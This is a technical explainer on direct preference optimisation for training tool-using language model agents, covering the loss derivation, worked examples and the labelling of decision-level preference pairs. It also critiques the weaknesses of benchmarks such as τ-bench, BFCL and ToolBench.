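# Preference Optimisation for Tool-Use Decisions in Language Model Agents

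## Tool-use decisions, preference pairs and the DPO loss

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons. Each training example contains one input, two possible outputs and a label marking one output as better. Training makes the better output more likely relative to the worse one. These methods were developed mainly for chatbots, where people compared two replies to the same question. Researchers now also apply them to language model agents, systems in which the model calls outside programs (tools) to look something up or change something, such as searching the web or issuing a refund. For agents, the two outputs are possible next actions, such as searching the order database and asking the customer for an order number, and the label marks which action was better at that point.

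The best-known method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It needs no separate model to score outputs and no live trial and error during training. Much of what goes right and wrong when people train agents with DPO follows from its one-line loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise.

### An agent as a sequence of decisions

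A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. In an agent, the continuation is either a message to the user or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. Software around the model runs the call and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from the longer text. *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this process as a series of states and actions. The state $s_t$ is the opening instruction plus every earlier call and its response. The action $a_t$ names a tool and sets its arguments. Questions to the user, refusals and final answers also count as actions. The model is then a policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives each possible action a probability in each state. A trajectory is one complete attempt at a task.

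A task from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, shows how many decisions hide in a small request. A customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so Davis cannot have both. Davis would settle for whichever saves more money, but wants to hear both amounts. One route to a correct result has ten decisions:

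1. Ask for an email address, or a name and postcode.
2. Call `find_user_id_by_name_zip` with the name and "80217".
3. Call `get_user_details` for the orders and payment methods on file.
4. Call `get_order_details` for the order with the bottle in it.
5. Call `get_product_details` for the pet bed, to find the cheapest version.
6. Make the same call for the office chair.
7. Call `calculate` to work out what the exchange would save.
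8. Tell Davis that only one of the two is possible, give both amounts (54.04 dollars for the return, 41.64 for the exchange) and ask which to do.
9. Call `return_delivered_order_items` with the right order, item and credit card.
10. Confirm the return and stop.

Most of these steps have a tempting alternative. At step 1 the agent could try a lookup with made-up details. At step 8 it could carry out the exchange, since Davis asked for one, but the policy would then permanently rule out the return.

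Suppose a task takes ten decisions, all of which have to be right, and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It then completes $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, of such tasks. At 97% per decision it completes 74%, so a gain of two points per decision adds fourteen points on the task. These figures are only a rough guide to scale, because an agent can usually repeat a failed lookup and mistakes tend to cluster. Still, this compounding explains why people train individual decisions that a model already gets mostly right.

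The mistakes are often small. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed retail attempts by GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested in 2024. In 55% of them, the agent filled in a wrong argument or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In another 25%, it made the wrong decision, such as exchanging one item immediately when the policy required it to collect all the items first. In the remaining fifth or so, it dealt with only part of what the customer wanted.

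### From demonstrations to comparisons

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The trainer collects trajectories from an expert, often a stronger model, and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the policy so that each expert action $a^*$ becomes more probable in its state:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s)$$

An action is a string of tokens, the word-pieces that a model writes one after another, so its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The sum excludes tool results and customer messages because they are part of the state.

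SFT teaches the model the format of a tool call and a reasonable default behaviour. Its data contains no examples of wrong actions. An expert trajectory for Davis's task has a question at step 1, but does not show that a lookup with an invented identifier would be wrong there. In tests by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o made about one call with a non-existent identifier for every two retail tasks, and GPT-3.5 made about two per task. Preference pairs add examples of wrong actions. Each pair consists of a state $s$, a chosen action $a_w$ and a rejected action $a_l$.

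To learn from such pairs one needs a model of how preferences arise. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every action has a hidden numerical reward $r(s,a)$ and that the probability of preferring one action to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(a_w \succ a_l \mid s) = \sigma\big(r(s,a_w) - r(s,a_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

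When two actions have equal rewards, the model predicts that each is preferred half the time. An action whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 is preferred 88% of the time. Adding the same amount to the reward of every action in a state leaves these probabilities unchanged, and the derivation below relies on this. The model cannot represent a judge who prefers asking to searching, searching to answering, and answering to asking. For an agent, the reward of a step in mid-task must account for everything that follows from it, since a lookup, for example, is good because of what the agent can do with the result.

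Before DPO, the standard recipe had two stages. Developers first fitted a reward model to the comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to find a policy with high reward that stayed close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy, normally taken after SFT. In a given state the second stage maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[r(s,a)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

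The KL divergence is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$ over actions drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Without the penalty, training could exploit errors in the reward model and push the policy towards strange behaviour that no comparison covered.

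### Deriving the loss

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this second problem has an exact solution on paper, and that the solution makes the separate reward model unnecessary. Writing out the KL term and gathering everything under one logarithm turns the objective into

$$-\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is almost a policy. Its values over all actions do not sum to 1, so divide it by their total, $Z(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$, and name the result:

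$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$$

The objective now equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(s)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimal policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with each action's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. A smaller β makes this scaling stronger. For example, if one action has reference probability 0.15 and reward 1, and every other action has reward 0, the optimal policy chooses that action 32% of the time at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the figure is more than 99.9%.

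Nobody can use this formula directly. $Z(s)$ is a sum over every string the model might write. But the formula also runs backwards, from a policy to the reward for which that policy would be optimal:

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s)$$

Bradley-Terry asks only for the difference between two rewards. Both actions in a pair start from the same state, so $\beta \log Z(s)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it cancels. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and taking the negative log-probability of the observed preference, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

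$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_w \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_l \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l \mid s)}\right)$$

The training objective averages this loss over all pairs. Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, $\hat r(s,a)$, equal to β times the log of the ratio of the action's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The difference between the two rewards is the preference gap, or margin, $m$. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so $m$ is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, for every pair.

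Both actions in a preference pair must start from the same state, which limits how agent data can be paired. Suppose someone pairs a good question from Davis's conversation with a bad search from another customer's. The states differ, so the two $Z$ terms differ, and $\beta \log Z(s) - \beta \log Z(s')$ stays in the formula with no practical way to compute it. The same problem arises when pairing the fifth steps of two attempts at one task if their tool results diverged at the third.

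### What a gradient step does

Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, which for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_w \mid s) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_l \mid s)\big]$$

The bracketed term gives the direction of the update, which raises the chosen action's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales the update. It starts at 0.5, rises to 0.88 if training has shifted the model toward the rejected action by a gap of $m = -2$, and falls to 0.12 at a gap of $m = +2$. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can make the model's text degenerate.

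The reference model enters only through the weight. The gap measures how much the policy's preference between the two actions has changed relative to the reference model, so it does not show which action the policy now favours. A pair that the SFT model already got right by a wide margin therefore starts with the same weight of one half as a pair it got badly wrong. The loss also keeps widening the gap after the chosen action becomes the more likely one. With β = 0.1, the weight falls to one tenth only after the odds of the chosen action against the rejected one have grown by a factor of $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion. The loss sets no upper limit on the gap because the weight never reaches zero.

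### A worked example with four actions

The arithmetic is easiest to follow if the agent chooses among a few actions instead of all possible strings. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) use the same simplification for their derivation in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*. At the first step of Davis's task, the agent does not yet know who is writing. After SFT, it has four options: search the database with a guessed identifier (probability 0.50), answer from general knowledge of return policies (0.30), ask for a name and postcode (0.15) or decline (0.05). The training data has one pair for this state, with "ask" chosen and "search" rejected.

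Let each action have its own independent logit, an unbounded score. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so the log of the ratio between two probabilities is the difference between their logits. The DPO gradient therefore raises the logit of "ask", lowers that of "search" by the same amount, and leaves the other two unchanged. Raising the first by 1 and lowering the second by 1 multiplies the weight of "ask" by $e$ and divides that of "search" by $e$. The four weights become 0.184, 0.300, 0.408 and 0.050, and dividing each by their sum, 0.942, gives the new probabilities. The last column of the table shows the result for +2 and −2.

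| Action | Before | Logits moved by 1 | Logits moved by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| search | 0.50 | 0.195 | 0.044 |
| answer | 0.30 | 0.319 | 0.197 |
| ask | 0.15 | 0.433 | 0.726 |
| decline | 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.033 |

With β = 0.1, the implicit reward after the first move is 0.106 for "ask" and −0.094 for "search". This gap of 0.2 reduces the loss only modestly, from 0.69 to 0.60, but the agent's most likely action has changed.

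The probabilities of "answer" and "decline" rise slightly at first, although the pair contains no information about either action. "Search" began with more probability than "ask", so it loses more than "ask" gains, and "answer" and "decline" share the difference. They stop rising when "ask" and "search" are equal, at about 0.305 each, with "answer" at 0.334. After that, "ask" gains more than "search" loses, so "answer" and "decline" become less likely. The ratio of "answer" to "decline" stays at six to one throughout.

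This matters if "answer" would mean telling Davis something untrue about the returns policy, because the early part of this training would then have made a second kind of mistake slightly more common while correcting the first. The first step of SFT on "ask" would instead move the four logits in proportion to −0.50, −0.30, +0.85 and −0.05, lowering each rival's logit in proportion to its current probability. Chen and Yuille (2026) prove in *Agentic-DPO* that if the rejected action is drawn at random from the reference model, the average first step of DPO is the SFT step scaled by β/2. The narrow effect in the table therefore comes from having a single rejected action, and which mistakes training suppresses depends on which ones are put into the pairs.

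The table is unrealistic because it treats the logits as independent. In a real network, actions are token strings that share most of their parameters, and one decision can be written in many ways. An update to the probability of "search" therefore also affects similar actions and other states. The chosen action can even lose probability while the loss improves, which cannot happen in the table. Researchers call this failure likelihood displacement.

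### Single decisions and whole trajectories

A pair can also consist of two complete attempts at the task, one successful and one failed. Chen, Wang and colleagues call such pairs path-wise, and pairs that branch from one state step-wise. The second kind is a decision-level pair. The DPO loss accepts both. Two attempts at one task share their first state, so $Z$ cancels as before. The chance of each tool result is the same under the policy and the reference model, so it drops out of their ratio too, and the implicit reward of a trajectory is simply the sum of the implicit rewards of its decisions. (Strictly, this requires tools and customers that respond the same way every time. Where their responses vary by chance the derivation is only approximate, because no policy can make a lucky reply more frequent.)

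In the DPO gradient, a pair of trajectories has a single weight, which multiplies every decision in both attempts. If a failed attempt at Davis's task made seven sound decisions and then carried out the exchange without asking, DPO pushes down the probability of all eight. This push cancels out for steps that the successful attempt also took in the same states. It doesn't cancel where the successful attempt looked up the office chair before the pet bed, or worded its first question differently, so the model becomes less likely to make some good lookups. A decision-level pair starts from the state after step 7 and compares only the message with both amounts and the premature exchange.

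Chen and Yuille compared the two approaches on τ-bench's retail tasks, using the same base models and expert data. Their own method, Agentic-DPO, uses decision-level pairs, while ETO applies DPO to full trajectories. With a 9-billion-parameter model, Agentic-DPO completed 41.4% of tasks (standard deviation 3.5 over three training runs), and ETO completed 20.9%, with a much larger standard deviation of 11.8. SFT alone reached 21.7%, so the trajectory pairs brought no improvement on average. With smaller models, ETO did improve on SFT and trailed Agentic-DPO by only six or seven points. Agentic-DPO also keeps an SFT term in its loss and trains on several textual forms of each action, so the type of pair may not account for all of its advantage.

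Trajectory pairs are much easier to label than decision-level pairs, because a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. A decision-level label marks one action as better than another in a given state, and the final result of a ten-step conversation is rarely enough to determine that.

### The benchmarks

τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays the customer, and a program compares the final database with the single correct outcome and looks for required information in the agent's messages. Davis's task counts as solved only if the agent's sole change to the database is the return of the bottle to the right card, and if both amounts appear in its messages. One wrong argument fails the whole task. An agent that returned the bottle without first asking for confirmation would still pass, although the shop's policy forbids it.

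Yao and colleagues also measure consistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent solves the same task in all of k separate attempts. GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but just under 25% in all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2%, so the failures were concentrated in some of the tasks. These scores are now out of date. In spring 2026, Sierra, the company that built the benchmark, reported that the best text models scored about 85%.

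*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong et al., 2025) added 114 telecom tasks in which the simulated customer also has tools, such as a switch for a phone's airplane mode. The agent has to talk the customer through part of the repair, and a program checks the final state, for instance that mobile data works. Success rates fell by around 20 points when the tested models had to guide a customer instead of controlling every tool themselves.

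*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) mainly tests whether a model writes correct calls. It checks the structure of each predicted call against a reference answer, and also tests whether the model abstains when no function fits the request. Version 3 has 3,951 single-turn cases and 1,000 multi-turn ones, according to *LoopTool* (2025).

BFCL's multi-turn part can penalise a model for choosing "ask" where it would not penalise an unnecessary "search". Its checker compares the state of a simulated service with the state that the reference calls produce. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, read the checker's code and found that superfluous calls are not penalised as long as the visible end state matches. The user is a fixed script that never replies to a proposal, so a model that stops to ask a question fails the turn whenever the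 reference answer contains a call. Of the 734 turns in the basic category, 322 involve deleting, sending, buying or something else that is hard to undo. In earlier work, Kovalenko and Redchych trained a model to confirm before such steps, which lowered its multi-turn accuracy by about 1.5 points.

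## TP-LLaMA and pairs taken from failed search branches

A decision-level pair needs two actions from the same state and a reason to think one is better. ToolBench, the dataset that Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) presented in *ToolLLM*, already contained many such states. It records how ChatGPT searched for solutions to more than 120,000 tasks, including the branches that failed. Chen and colleagues used steps from the failed branches as the rejected actions in their pairs, then trained a model on the pairs with DPO. They called the pairs ToolPreference and the model ToolPrefer-LLaMA, or TP-LLaMA.

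### The search trees in ToolBench

Qin and colleagues gathered 16,464 APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace. ChatGPT wrote tasks that needed these APIs and then tried to solve them with live calls. When it worked straight from the first call to an answer, an early mistake often trapped it in a loop, and in a trial it passed only 35.3% of tasks. Repeated runs raised the figure to 44.5%, while a tree search with the same budget reached 63.8%.

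The search is depth-first. ChatGPT makes a call, reads the response and makes the next call, until it uses one of two special functions. "Finish with Final Answer" ends the whole search, while "Finish by Giving Up" ends only the current branch. After a branch is given up, the software returns to an earlier step and prompts ChatGPT again, listing what it has already tried there and asking for something different. Qin and colleagues trained their own model, ToolLLaMA, on the successful path from each tree and dropped the other branches.

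### Turning a tree into pairs

Chen and colleagues illustrate their method with a small tree, whose numbers follow the order of the search:

```
0 ─┬─ 1 ── 2                        failed
   ├─ 3 ─┬─ 4 ── 5 ── 6             failed
   │     └─ 7 ── 8                  failed
   └─ 9 ─┬─ 10 ── 11                failed
         └─ 12 ── 13 ── 14 ── 15    final answer
```

The rule is to walk along the successful path and, wherever it branches, prefer the child on the path to each of its siblings. The path branches at nodes 0 and 9, which gives three pairs:

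- from node 0, step 9 over step 1;
- from node 0, step 9 over step 3;
- from node 9, step 12 over step 10.

Node 3 also branches, but both branches failed, so it yields no pair. Steps 13, 14 and 15 have no siblings, so the model is trained on them only through SFT. The path-wise alternative would pair the whole successful path with each of the four failed paths.

In one real pair, a user wants the details, reviews and offers for a product, plus search results for a phone charger. The agent has already fetched the details and the reviews. The chosen action fetches the offers, and the rejected one fetches the details again, so the label is hard to dispute.

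The method produced 69,393 pairs from 42,192 trees, which is small by later standards. *TOUMAII* (2026) offers about 4.5 million tool-calling pairs. Its pipeline compares a model's call with a reference call and discards more than half of the 9.65 million candidates, including all pairs whose two calls score the same. ToolBench has no reference calls because the live APIs keep changing and most tasks have many valid solutions.

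Before training, Chen and colleagues removed the prompts that listed ChatGPT's earlier attempts and asked for something different. ChatGPT had seen this list when it produced step 9, but the trained model doesn't see it. DPO therefore pushes the model to begin with the step that ChatGPT reached only on its third try. If this works, the model should need less searching.

### Step-wise against path-wise pairs

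Chen and colleagues give two reasons for comparing single steps rather than whole paths. They argue that a model trained on whole paths may learn only to tell right from wrong final responses to particular tasks, and so do poorly on new tasks and tools. They also say that an agent picks each call after reading the response to the previous one, so learning preferences over whole paths doesn't match how it works.

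The practical objection to training on whole paths is weaker than it looks, because DPO on two paths still trains each call in its own state. A better objection is that whole paths also penalise the sound calls in a failed attempt. Step-wise pairs only partly solve this problem, because they reject step 10 even if the only mistake was giving up at step 11.

Chen and colleagues did not train a model on path-wise pairs from the same trees, so their results cannot settle the question. In their conference slides, they repeat the two reasons, again without an experiment. Chen and Yuille's τ-bench comparison is more direct evidence. In it, decision-level pairs did better than ETO's trajectory pairs, although the two methods also differed in other ways.

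*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training agents, also recommends step-wise pairs. It describes building them without a search tree, by finding two attempts that reached the same web page with the same goal and then diverged. An automatic checker has already passed or failed each step. For example, if the goal required high priority and the agent set the field to "Low", that step fails regardless of how the attempt ended.

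### Training and results

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B with SFT on 11,142 examples, then with DPO on 8,202 of the pairs, using β = 0.5. With this setting, a pair's weight in the gradient falls to one tenth once the odds of the chosen action against the rejected one have grown 81-fold, so each pair loses its influence much sooner than at the default β of 0.1.

TP-LLaMA was trained on only part of the available data because using more seemed to hurt performance. With 44,412 SFT examples and 41,226 preference pairs, the pass rate in the hardest test setting was 0.36, compared with 0.61 for the final model. The paper suggests overfitting as a likely cause. The number of SFT examples and the number of pairs increased together, so the extra pairs may not have caused the drop.

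The six test settings differ in whether a task needs one tool, several tools from one category, or tools from different categories. They also differ in whether the task gives a new instruction for tools seen in training, involves new tools from a category seen in training, or involves tools from a new category. Five settings have 200 tasks each, and the hardest has 100. All models used depth-first search at test time, with at most 200 actions per task.

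The average pass rate over the six settings was 0.53 after SFT and 0.65 after DPO. Among runs that ended with a Finish call, the average number of search steps fell from 32.06 to 22.62. ChatGPT also compared each model's solutions with its own, and preferred the SFT model's 61% of the time and TP-LLaMA's 65%.

The gains also appeared with three other base models. The average pass rate rose from 0.47 to 0.62 for Mistral-7B, from 0.57 to 0.65 for Qwen1.5-7B and from 0.47 to 0.65 for Gemma-7B, and the number of steps fell by 18% to 33%. But DPO does not always help models of this size. *FinTrace* (2026) reports that, on long financial tasks with a pool of 30 tools, an 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on every metric after DPO than after SFT alone, while a 32-billion-parameter model improved.

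One control is missing. TP-LLaMA saw thousands of further expert actions as the chosen halves of its pairs, and Chen and colleagues did not try SFT on those actions alone. Extra demonstrations probably explain little of the gain, because ToolLLaMA had far more of them and its average pass rate was only 0.49. (Its answers came from an earlier run, when the APIs may have behaved differently.)

### What counted as a pass

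Under the original definition, a run passed if it ended with a call to "Finish with Final Answer" and the answer contained no words such as "sorry" or "apologize". The answer did not have to be correct.

In one test task, a festival organiser wants award-winning videos from Vimeo, people to invite as judges, and a streaming link for a YouTube video. The Vimeo tools were down. TP-LLaMA tried two of them, moved on to YouTube and returned the link. The SFT model kept retrying Vimeo, never called the YouTube tool and gave up. TP-LLaMA did better here, but its run would also have passed if it had invented a list of judges.

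The way the pairs are built favours this measure. A successful path never contains a give-up call, so any such call in a pair is the rejected action. Chen and colleagues note that TP-LLaMA tends to offer partial answers rather than give up, whereas ToolLLaMA more often abandons the task.

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues tested the models again under a revised definition of a pass from ToolBench's developers. A run still has to end with a final answer, but a GPT model now judges whether that answer resolves the request. If it doesn't, the run still passes if the judge decides that the available tools could not have solved the task. Chen and colleagues used two versions of GPT-3.5 as judges. Each cell below gives the pass rate after SFT and then after DPO.

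| Test setting | Original definition | Revised, gpt-3.5-turbo-16k | Revised, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool, new instructions | 0.47 → 0.55 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.33 → 0.37 |
| One tool, new tools | 0.53 → 0.65 | 0.29 → 0.37 | 0.40 → 0.40 |
| One tool, new categories | 0.72 → 0.80 | 0.39 → 0.48 | 0.40 → 0.41 |
| Several tools in one category, new instructions | 0.48 → 0.62 | 0.28 → 0.35 | 0.64 → 0.65 |
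| Several tools in one category, new categories | 0.63 → 0.67 | 0.29 → 0.36 | 0.55 → 0.63 |
| Tools from different categories, new instructions | 0.35 → 0.61 | 0.28 → 0.35 | 0.60 → 0.69 |
| Average | 0.53 → 0.65 | 0.29 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.53 |

The average gain of twelve points shrinks to seven with one judge and three with the other. TP-LLaMA's lead over ToolLLaMA falls even further, from sixteen points to four and two. With 1,100 tasks, a gap of two or three points could easily arise by chance, so the last column is weak evidence on its own. Some of the shrinkage may come from the retest itself. Chen and colleagues used accounts with strict access limits, as low as five calls a month for some APIs, which left fewer valid tasks, especially among those that needed several tools.

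The saving in steps also needs careful interpretation because each average includes only the runs that its model finished, so the two averages cover different sets of tasks. A model that gives a partial answer sooner will also take fewer steps.

Newer models have long overtaken all of these. On StableToolBench, a later benchmark built on ToolBench, Chen and Yuille raised the accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter model from 57.1% after SFT to 90.9%. TP-LLaMA still establishes that the discarded branches of a search can supply decision-level pairs without new searches or human labels. Adding DPO on those pairs to SFT improved the average under every definition and judge, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the judge.

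### Whether the rejected actions were worse

In each pair, one child is labelled as preferred only because the search found an answer below it and none below the other. The failed child may still have been a sound action. In the example tree, step 3 could have been a good call followed by bad choices at steps 4 and 7. Tools also break for reasons unrelated to the agent, as Vimeo's did.

The search order adds a bias. Because the search stops at the first answer, the chosen child is always the last one ChatGPT proposed at that node, and the rejected children are its earlier proposals. Yet Qin and colleagues found that a model ranking such siblings usually ranked the first proposal highest, so they dropped the ranking step.

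The order in which the search tries actions can affect how many preference labels are right. Suppose a state allows two actions, A and B, and the search tries each at most once. A leads to an answer 60% of the time and B 40%. If the search tries A first, it produces a pair only when A fails and B succeeds, which happens 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. The label is then wrong, because it prefers B. If the search tries B first, it produces a correctly labelled pair 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. In random order, 69% of the labels are right. But if ChatGPT proposes the better action first 80% of the time, 64% of the labels are wrong.

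The labels are more reliable when one action is much worse. With success rates of 90% and 10%, and the better action still first 80% of the time, only about 5% of the labels are wrong. Pairs like the repeated product lookup are therefore fairly reliable, while a pair of two reasonable calls may be little better than noise. A real search can also try several continuations below a child before leaving it, as it did below step 3, which makes a failure more informative than in this calculation.

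Chen and colleagues did not measure how many labels were wrong. They acknowledge that the quality of the search paths still needs evaluation and suggest that adding deliberately poor actions at chosen nodes might work better. Qin and colleagues found that human experts often disagreed about which of two solution paths was better, so people might not agree on the right labels.

One alternative is to judge each call separately. In *StepTool*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that TP-LLaMA's training neglects the quality of intermediate decisions. They used simple rules and GPT-4 to score whether each call succeeded and how much it contributed to the final answer, then trained on these scores with reinforcement learning. A sound call can receive some credit even in a failed attempt, but the training depends on GPT-4's judgement of how much each call contributed.

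*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) kept outcome-based labels but changed how the tree grows. The model in training first makes several complete attempts. The software then picks random steps from those attempts and has the model continue from each one, whether or not the original attempt succeeded. Each branch receives credit from all the attempts below it. This removes the bias towards the last proposal.

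For tasks that either succeed or fail, Ji and colleagues show that comparing branches within a tree gives an update that differs from step-level DPO only in its weight. The weight in the tree update is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's chance of success from that state. It peaks at 0.25 when success and failure are equally likely and drops below 0.05 when the model succeeds 95% of the time. DPO's weight starts at one half regardless of $p$.

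To keep offline pairs, one can instead run both actions to the end of the task before labelling them, as in *Davinci-Tool* (2026). Even with perfect labels, the rejected actions in ToolBench's trees would be ChatGPT's mistakes, which LLaMA may not make. Chen and Yuille, by contrast, draw the rejected actions from the model they are training.

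## Critical Step Optimization, Davinci-Tool and pairs checked by replay

When pairs are taken from failed search branches, a step counts as bad if nothing the search tried after it led to an answer. This is a crude solution to credit assignment, the old reinforcement learning problem of working out which decisions in a sequence were responsible for the result. A failed attempt at Mei Davis's return can contain seven sound decisions and one that caused the failure. In a successful attempt, the agent can make a call with a guessed customer identifier that does no harm because it then asks for the real details.

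Let $q(s,a)$ be the probability that the agent completes the task if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then continues as usual. The label on a pair is correct if the preferred action has a higher probability of success than the rejected one, that is, if $q(s,a_w) > q(s,a_l)$. Developers cannot observe $q$ directly, so they estimate it from final results, from the judgement of a model or a person, or by replay, which means returning to the state, taking a different action and seeing how the task ends. $q$ depends on the agent as well as the action, so a clever first move has a low $q$ if the agent cannot follow it up.

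### Labels from outcomes, judges and people

ETO, the trajectory-level method that did poorly in Chen and Yuille's τ-bench comparison, uses only final results. In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) first train a model on expert trajectories with SFT. The model then attempts each training task once, and ETO pairs its attempt with the expert's whenever their final rewards differ. With Llama-2-7B, DPO on these pairs raised the average reward from 63.1 to 67.4 out of 100 on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from 53.0 to 65.0 on unfamiliar experiments in ScienceWorld, a text-based science simulation. Coarse labels can therefore work well, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the agent as if it had gone wrong from its first action, when real attempts often go wrong partway through.

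Song and colleagues also tried single-step pairs. The software replayed the expert's first few actions, the model chose the next one, and the final reward determined whether that choice counted as good or bad. With the same training settings as before, the WebShop score fell to 8.3, below the 17.9 of the original chat model with no agent training. Cutting the learning rate tenfold and raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 brought it back to 62.8, still just short of SFT. They suspect that the final reward was a poor estimate of each action's quality. The recovery under gentler settings suggests that overly large updates were also part of the problem.

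*Iterative Tool Usage Exploration for Multimodal Agents via Step-wise Preference Tuning* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents SPORT, a method for agents that work with images and files as well as text. A language model generates the training tasks, so there are no known correct answers to check results against. At each step, the agent proposes five actions and the software runs all of them. A second language model judges the results and picks the best action. That action is paired with each of the other four as the preferred choice, and the agent continues from it.

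This produced about 16,000 pairs. Compared with SFT alone, answer accuracy rose from 53.9% to 60.3% on GTA, a benchmark of tool tasks with images, and from 17.0% to 20.6% on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, file reading and multi-step reasoning. When 20 researchers judged samples of the same steps, they agreed with the judge 82% of the time.

Many of these judgements were probably easy. Code errors occurred in 82% of the rejected actions and 18% of the chosen ones, and a judge can spot a crash without predicting what happens later. Judging is harder when both actions run without errors. At step 8 of Davis's task, the premature exchange returns a success message from the database, while the correct action, a question to the customer, returns nothing until Davis replies. A judge that looks only at immediate results could easily prefer the exchange.

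Ashraf, Nawaz and colleagues (2025), in *MATRIX*, used nearly the same procedure to make 11,000 pairs. On Agent-X, another benchmark of visual tasks, their model's goal accuracy rose from 0.31 after SFT to 0.39 after DPO. Two of the limitations they list concern the labels: the judge may fail on unfamiliar kinds of task, and the method does not assign credit over the whole trajectory.

People can judge the steps instead. Gao, Sheng and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations*, using a simulated town whose characters organise events such as a coffee tasting. At each step, GPT-4o proposed three outputs, and one of eight software engineers picked the best or wrote a better one. This produced 57,239 pairs in four weeks. Only one engineer labelled each step, so there is no measure of how often two engineers would have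 agreed.

GPT-4o also ranked its own proposals. When the step was a choice of action, its top choice matched the person's 39.6% of the time, only slightly above the 33% expected from guessing. SPORT's judge agreed with people far more often, but it had access to execution results and could reject many broken programs. An AI judge that agrees with people about code may still disagree with them about what a character with a given goal should do next.

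The human pairs added little after SFT on the preferred outputs. Across three models, SFT raised scores on a five-point scale by 0.2 to 1.1. DPO then changed the five average scores by between −0.04 and +0.21.

### How often a single replay misleads

Replay tests which action is better instead of relying on opinion, but a single run of each action is weak evidence. Suppose action A leads to success 50% of the time and action B 40% of the time, and each is tried once, with the pair kept only if the outcomes differ. A succeeds and B fails in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of cases, while A fails and B succeeds in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. Half of all comparisons therefore produce a pair, and 40% of those pairs favour the worse action.

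Trying each action several times and comparing the number of successes reduces the error, though slowly:

| Runs per action | Comparisons with a winner | Winners that are the worse action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 5 | 76% | 34% |
| 20 | 90% | 24% |
| 100 | 98% | 7% |

The uncertainty in a success rate shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. Alternatively, a stricter filter can keep only pairs whose success counts differ by at least three. With five runs per action, this lowers the error to 21% but leaves only one comparison in eight.

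As with the search-tree pairs, wrong labels occur mainly when the two actions are almost equally good, so they do less harm than one would expect from these figures. The bigger problem with near-ties is that they fill the training data with pairs from which the model learns very little.

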